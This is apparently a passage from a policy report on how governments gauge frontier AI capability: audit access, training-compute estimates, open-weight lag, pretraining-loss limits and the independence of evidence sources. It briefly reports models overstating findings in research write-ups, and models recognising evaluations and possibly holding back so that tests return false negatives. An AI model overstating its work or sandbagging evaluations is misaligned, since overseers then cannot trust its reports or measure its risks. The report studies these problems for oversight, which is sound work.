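An institute that can't get deep access to a model might hope to compensate by asking more questions or using more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this idea in November 2026. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that examines another model. They varied the probe's size, the number of questions it could ask and how much of the model's inner workings it could see, and ran every combination 64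 times.

| What the probe looked for | Models it examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| A gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger probe |
| A developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | More access |
| Lies in a chatbot's replies | Four open-weight language models | Access to one internal layer |

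The gap between groups shows in a model's answers, so a probe with enough questions could measure it without access to the model's internals. But when a probe had access only to the classifier's final yes-or-no prediction, it did no better than guessing at detecting swapped responses, however large it was and however many questions it used.

Goyal and colleagues scored probes for detecting lies on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of lies from honest replies. With 3,000 example conversations but no access to the model's internal layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With 100 conversations and one internal layer, they averaged 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 examples.

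Their main conclusion is that an auditor can sometimes make up for less of one resource with more of another, but how much more depends on the task. A developer that refuses deep access could reasonably offer more queries instead for some audits, but for others no number of queries would be enough.

Goyal and colleagues use "compute" to mean the size of the probe, which never exceeded about 200,000 parameters, small enough for a laptop, so their results don't show how many chips a government should buy. None of their tasks measured a dangerous capability. With the most data and access, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lie to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Before using such a probe to look for a model hiding its skills, an institute would need evidence that the probe worked on that kind of deception.

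### Estimating how much computing went into training

Training compute is useful as a clue because an outsider can estimate it without touching the model. The usual formula is:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run.

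Suppose a developer trained a model for 90 days on a machine like Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the training run would use about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, above the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

A second method works for open-weight models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens would need 6 × 400 billion × 7 trillion operations, which is also about 1.7 × 10²⁵. If the two methods give very different results, one of the inputs is probably wrong. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula includes only those parameters.

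Small uncertainties in the inputs can combine into a large one in the estimate. If an outsider knows only that the developer used between 4,000 and 7,000 such chips for 60 to 120 days, at 30 to 50% utilisation, the total could be anywhere from 0.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵, a sixfold range that includes the EU's threshold. The peak speed can also mislead. Isambard-AI's advertised speed of 21 "AI exaFLOPS" assumes 8-bit arithmetic and a shortcut that skips some calculations, and using that figure in the example would make the estimate about four times too high.

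The largest error may come from not knowing what the chips were used for. A data centre that looks big enough to train a frontier model may be used mostly to answer customers' requests, and DSIT expects such work to account for most demand. A developer can also split training between sites or decline to publish its figures. An official who can demand the developer's records can answer most of these questions without estimating.

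### From computing power to capability

Even an exact figure for training compute would leave a model's capability uncertain. Larger training runs have produced better models fairly predictably, but better methods keep reducing the computing that a given capability requires. If Barnett is right that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a model trained two years from now could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with between a ninth and a 3,600th of the computing, and a fixed compute threshold would miss it.

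Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, add that a system can improve a great deal after training ends. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind. They are criticising any policy that relies mainly on examining a model before release, but their argument also weakens the inference from training compute. They describe three sources of improvement:

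- **More computing at the time of use.** With a new way of combining many attempts, a Chinese model with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini.
- **Better tools and scaffolding.** Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Restricted assets.** A government could combine a model with classified data or specialised hardware that its developer never had. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

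These improvements often cost little compared with training, and once someone publishes a scaffold, anyone can copy it. Developers therefore can't anticipate everything users will build. AISI's results with larger token budgets support the same conclusion.

Goemans and colleagues also consider the reply that the underlying model still limits what tools or extra computing can achieve. Many of the most impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. McFadyen and colleagues' results support this reply. Newer models could reliably solve more tasks on all six benchmarks where the study compared generations. They also gain more from a large token budget, so extra computing seems to work best on a model that is already strong.

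Goemans and colleagues answer that cheap improvements still put dangerous skills within reach of more people, even if the strongest systems remain at the frontier. For example, as of mid-April 2026, only Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, but Crosley reports that an open-weight model had also done so by 23 July. Anyone with enough hardware could then add tools to that model or run it for longer without its developer knowing.

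Training compute is more useful for deciding which companies to examine than for predicting what officials will find. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so officials can start with a short list, and a false alarm results only in an unnecessary evaluation. But a model trained with little compute isn't necessarily harmless, particularly if it specialises in a field like biology or uses unusually good tools.

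Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public benchmarks and software sites for new techniques, and reassessing released models when a new technique appears. A government with its own chips could reassess open-weight models at any time. The researchers also consider monitoring cloud customers for unusual surges in computing, but they doubt that misuse would reliably stand out from ordinary heavy use. They also see serious privacy obstacles.

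## Where the routes agree and disagree

When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's score on a set of science questions matched the developer's, but CAISI reached a very different view of how good the model was. Comparing sources like this is one of the few checks governments have on claims about AI capabilities, but it works only if the sources are independent, and often they aren't.

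### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sides mostly used different tests, so their results could differ without either misreporting a score. The table gives some of CAISI's results.

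| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |

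The models look equal if you read only the first three rows. The last two tests use questions that aren't public, so they are probably a better guide to how V4 Pro handles new problems. CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, so it can't have picked the ones DeepSeek failed. Its choice of subjects could still favour American models, and it belongs to a government with an interest in the result.

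CAISI turns such scores into months by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI uses the full set of results to estimate each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) together, then looks for the American model whose ability matches V4 Pro's. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A 200-point difference triples the odds of success, so Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds on a given task. The calculation gives equal weight to five subjects, so the eight-month lag averages subjects in which V4 Pro had caught up and subjects in which it was further behind.

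The UK institute looked only at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released from January to September 2025. A separate study, summarised in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, put an earlier model from Z.ai, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind.

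| Source | Model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures | V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | Attack on a simulated network | More than 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
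| Separate study | GLM-5 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 months |

The government and independent figures agree more closely than they first appear to. For both models AISI tested, the lag was longer on the simulated network than on short tasks. The network requires a model to sustain a plan over 32 steps. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

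The apparent narrowing of the gap since 2025 rests on two models, which AISI compared with American models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps. Open-weight models might take longer to match those. A first indication came in July, when NIST published results from a joint AISI and CAISI test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model due to become open-weight later that month. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16, so by this measure K3 was about five months behind. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, only three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while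 the best American models did so on about 20.

An official could therefore defend a lag of either three or five months for the same model on the same test. The three-month figure is more relevant to a company that wants to know when a determined attacker might first succeed, while the five-month figure is more relevant to an analyst comparing the two countries' developers.

The testers' computing budget can matter more than any of this. In the separate study, rerunning the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens raised the length of task it could complete half the time from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The same study found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months. At that rate, the increase equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than the whole lag, though part of it may come from giving the model a second chance. AISI gave every model the same limit,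 and its pairings didn't change when it raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

Measuring the lag in months also ignores price. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. Every lag figure here is also measured against models that American developers have released, which by November were well behind their unreleased models.

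### How fast capabilities are rising

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures for log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which developers usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety limits. He acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, which makes the disclosure more believable than one without that drawback.

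Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. An evaluator gives the model a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that gave it 55% would score 0.60, so lower is better. The measurement comes after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems.

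OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the right token had been rising by about 2% a year and was now rising by about 17%. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the loss was falling between four and ten times as fast, depending on how METR drew the trend lines.

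A government that took this as a sevenfold acceleration in capability would probably be badly wrong, since nobody else has measured anything like it. Two indexes that combine many benchmark scores, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no change of pace at that time.

| Measure | Who supplied the data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | OpenAI | Fell 4 to 10 times as fast from early 2026 |
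| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Anthropic | Fell faster in 2026, but less clearly |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | Anthropic | Rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 |
| Epoch AI's index | Epoch AI | Rose about twice as fast from 2024; no break in early 2026 |
| Length of hacking tasks | AISI | Estimated doubling time cut from 8 months to 4.7 by February 2026 |

These measures generally show that progress has sped up at some point since 2024, but they differ on when and by how much. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. It found none on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

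Loss can mislead in both directions because it leaves out everything that happens after the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An official who tracked only loss would have thought AI had stalled during some of its fastest improvement.

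Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much models improve when their loss stays the same. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, a limit on how far loss can fall could at most halve the speed of progress.

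Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, and published Anthropic's own curve. According to Techkoll, large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved Anthropic's models with almost no change in loss. Kaplan also worried that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Each would presumably prefer a limit that constrained its rival first, and outsiders can't yet tell which company a limit on loss would favour.

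Developers could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but there are subtler ones, such as choosing training data that worsens the score in a way that is hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if outsiders can inspect the training methods and data and briefly retrain a model to bring out hidden skills. No outsiders have checked OpenAI's current figures this way. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the early part of the curve, and that the sample of code was small.

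The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because it affects what officials should expect next. METR thinks that AI assistance probably drove much of the speed-up at Anthropic but has no decisive evidence, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported. Two pseudonymous writers on LessWrong offer more ordinary explanations:

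- gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up all at once.
- nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, before AI agents could have helped much. Anthropic's later speed-up could be the same change in training methods arriving a year late.

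If these writers are right, both companies should settle into a steady pace. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve. In a lightly reviewed note on 5 December, some METR researchers offered a less alarming hypothesis for why the loss broke its trend and the indexes didn't. They suggested that models differ in how well they use long written reasoning, and that using it well raises benchmark scores without changing the loss. Another year of data would help separate these explanations, but a government may have to decide sooner.

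### Whether AI can do AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic say they are building automated AI researchers, and Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. One researcher argues in METR's *Notes* that this figure implies coding agents make them more than twice as productive. But as with the staff surveys and trials of AI assistance, more output doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

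Epoch AI tested a stronger claim, that AI could do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated their findings.

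This counts against the idea that the models on sale in the summer of 2026 could run AI research by themselves. It doesn't contradict what the developers say about faster research. People at Anthropic choose the problems and judge the results, so AI could double their speed without being able to replace them.

It is less clear how strongly this result counts as evidence. The experiment used only one target, and a low score on any test may reflect poor elicitation. The target was also a published success, and most human research ideas fail, so a good human researcher with the same budget might have fallen well short too. The developers' unreleased models may do much better. Two newer models beat Sol, but their training data already included the human method, so their results show little about invention. Researchers will have to keep finding new targets, because each one becomes useless once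 it enters the training data.

Tests of ordinary work suggest a similar gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic checks.

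Of these sources, only Epoch AI both ran its own test and has no model to sell. METR had far better access to Anthropic's research, but its headline figure came from Anthropic's benchmark index. Repeating Epoch's experiment on the models that developers use internally would be most useful to an official worried about AI that improves itself, but only the developers can allow it.

### What a second source adds

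An invented example shows how much a second test can help. Suppose one model in five has some dangerous capability. Developers report the capability as absent for 95% of harmless models, but they also miss or omit it for 50% of dangerous ones. A government institute then runs its own test, which also finds nothing in 95% of harmless models but misses the capability in only 30% of dangerous ones.

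Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless. The developers report "absent" for 100 of the dangerous ones and 760 of the harmless ones, so a model with this report has a 100 in 860 chance of being dangerous, or 11.6%. If the institute's errors have nothing to do with the developers', it misses 30 of those 100 dangerous models and clears 722 of the 760 harmless ones. That leaves 30 in 752, or 4.0%. The same calculation in odds is:

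(20/80) × (50/95) × (30/95) ≈ 0.042, or a probability of about 4.0%

| Evidence | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Developer reports "absent" | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
| Independent test also finds nothing | 30 | 722 | 4.0% |
| Second test merely repeats the developer's answer | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
| Second test repeats that answer half the time and is independent otherwise | 65 | 741 | 8.1% |
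| Independent test finds the capability after all | 70 | 38 | 65% |

A second report that copies the first adds no information, even if it is official, and partial copying loses much of the benefit. An independent test is most valuable in the last row, where a single disagreement with the developer raises the chance of danger from about one in nine to two in three.

Many of the sources that governments use overlap. A system card, the model report sent to the EU AI Office and the transparency report required in California may all describe the same tests by the same developer. METR's sevenfold figure comes from a careful analysis of OpenAI's 13 measurements, so it can't reveal an error in them. The AISI directors' letter to the prime minister probably relied in part on developers' disclosures. Two governments tested Kimi K3 jointly, so their result counts as one piece of evidence.

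Some overlaps are less obvious. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 using the standard agent in Inspect, the testing software that AISI publishes. Sharing software makes results easier to compare, but a weakness in that agent could lower both institutes' scores for the same model. Epoch's and METR's indexes both put no limit on how much a model writes before answering. If that is why neither index shows the change in OpenAI's loss, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

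CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek was informative because CAISI asked different questions, had its own copy of the model and did not need DeepSeek's goodwill.

The model itself can also cause errors that changing the tester won't fix. In work published in METR's notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that the environment looks fake or that a task is a trap. If a model held back whenever it recognised a test for dangerous skills, the developer, AISI and CAISI could each run a different test and all get the same false negative.
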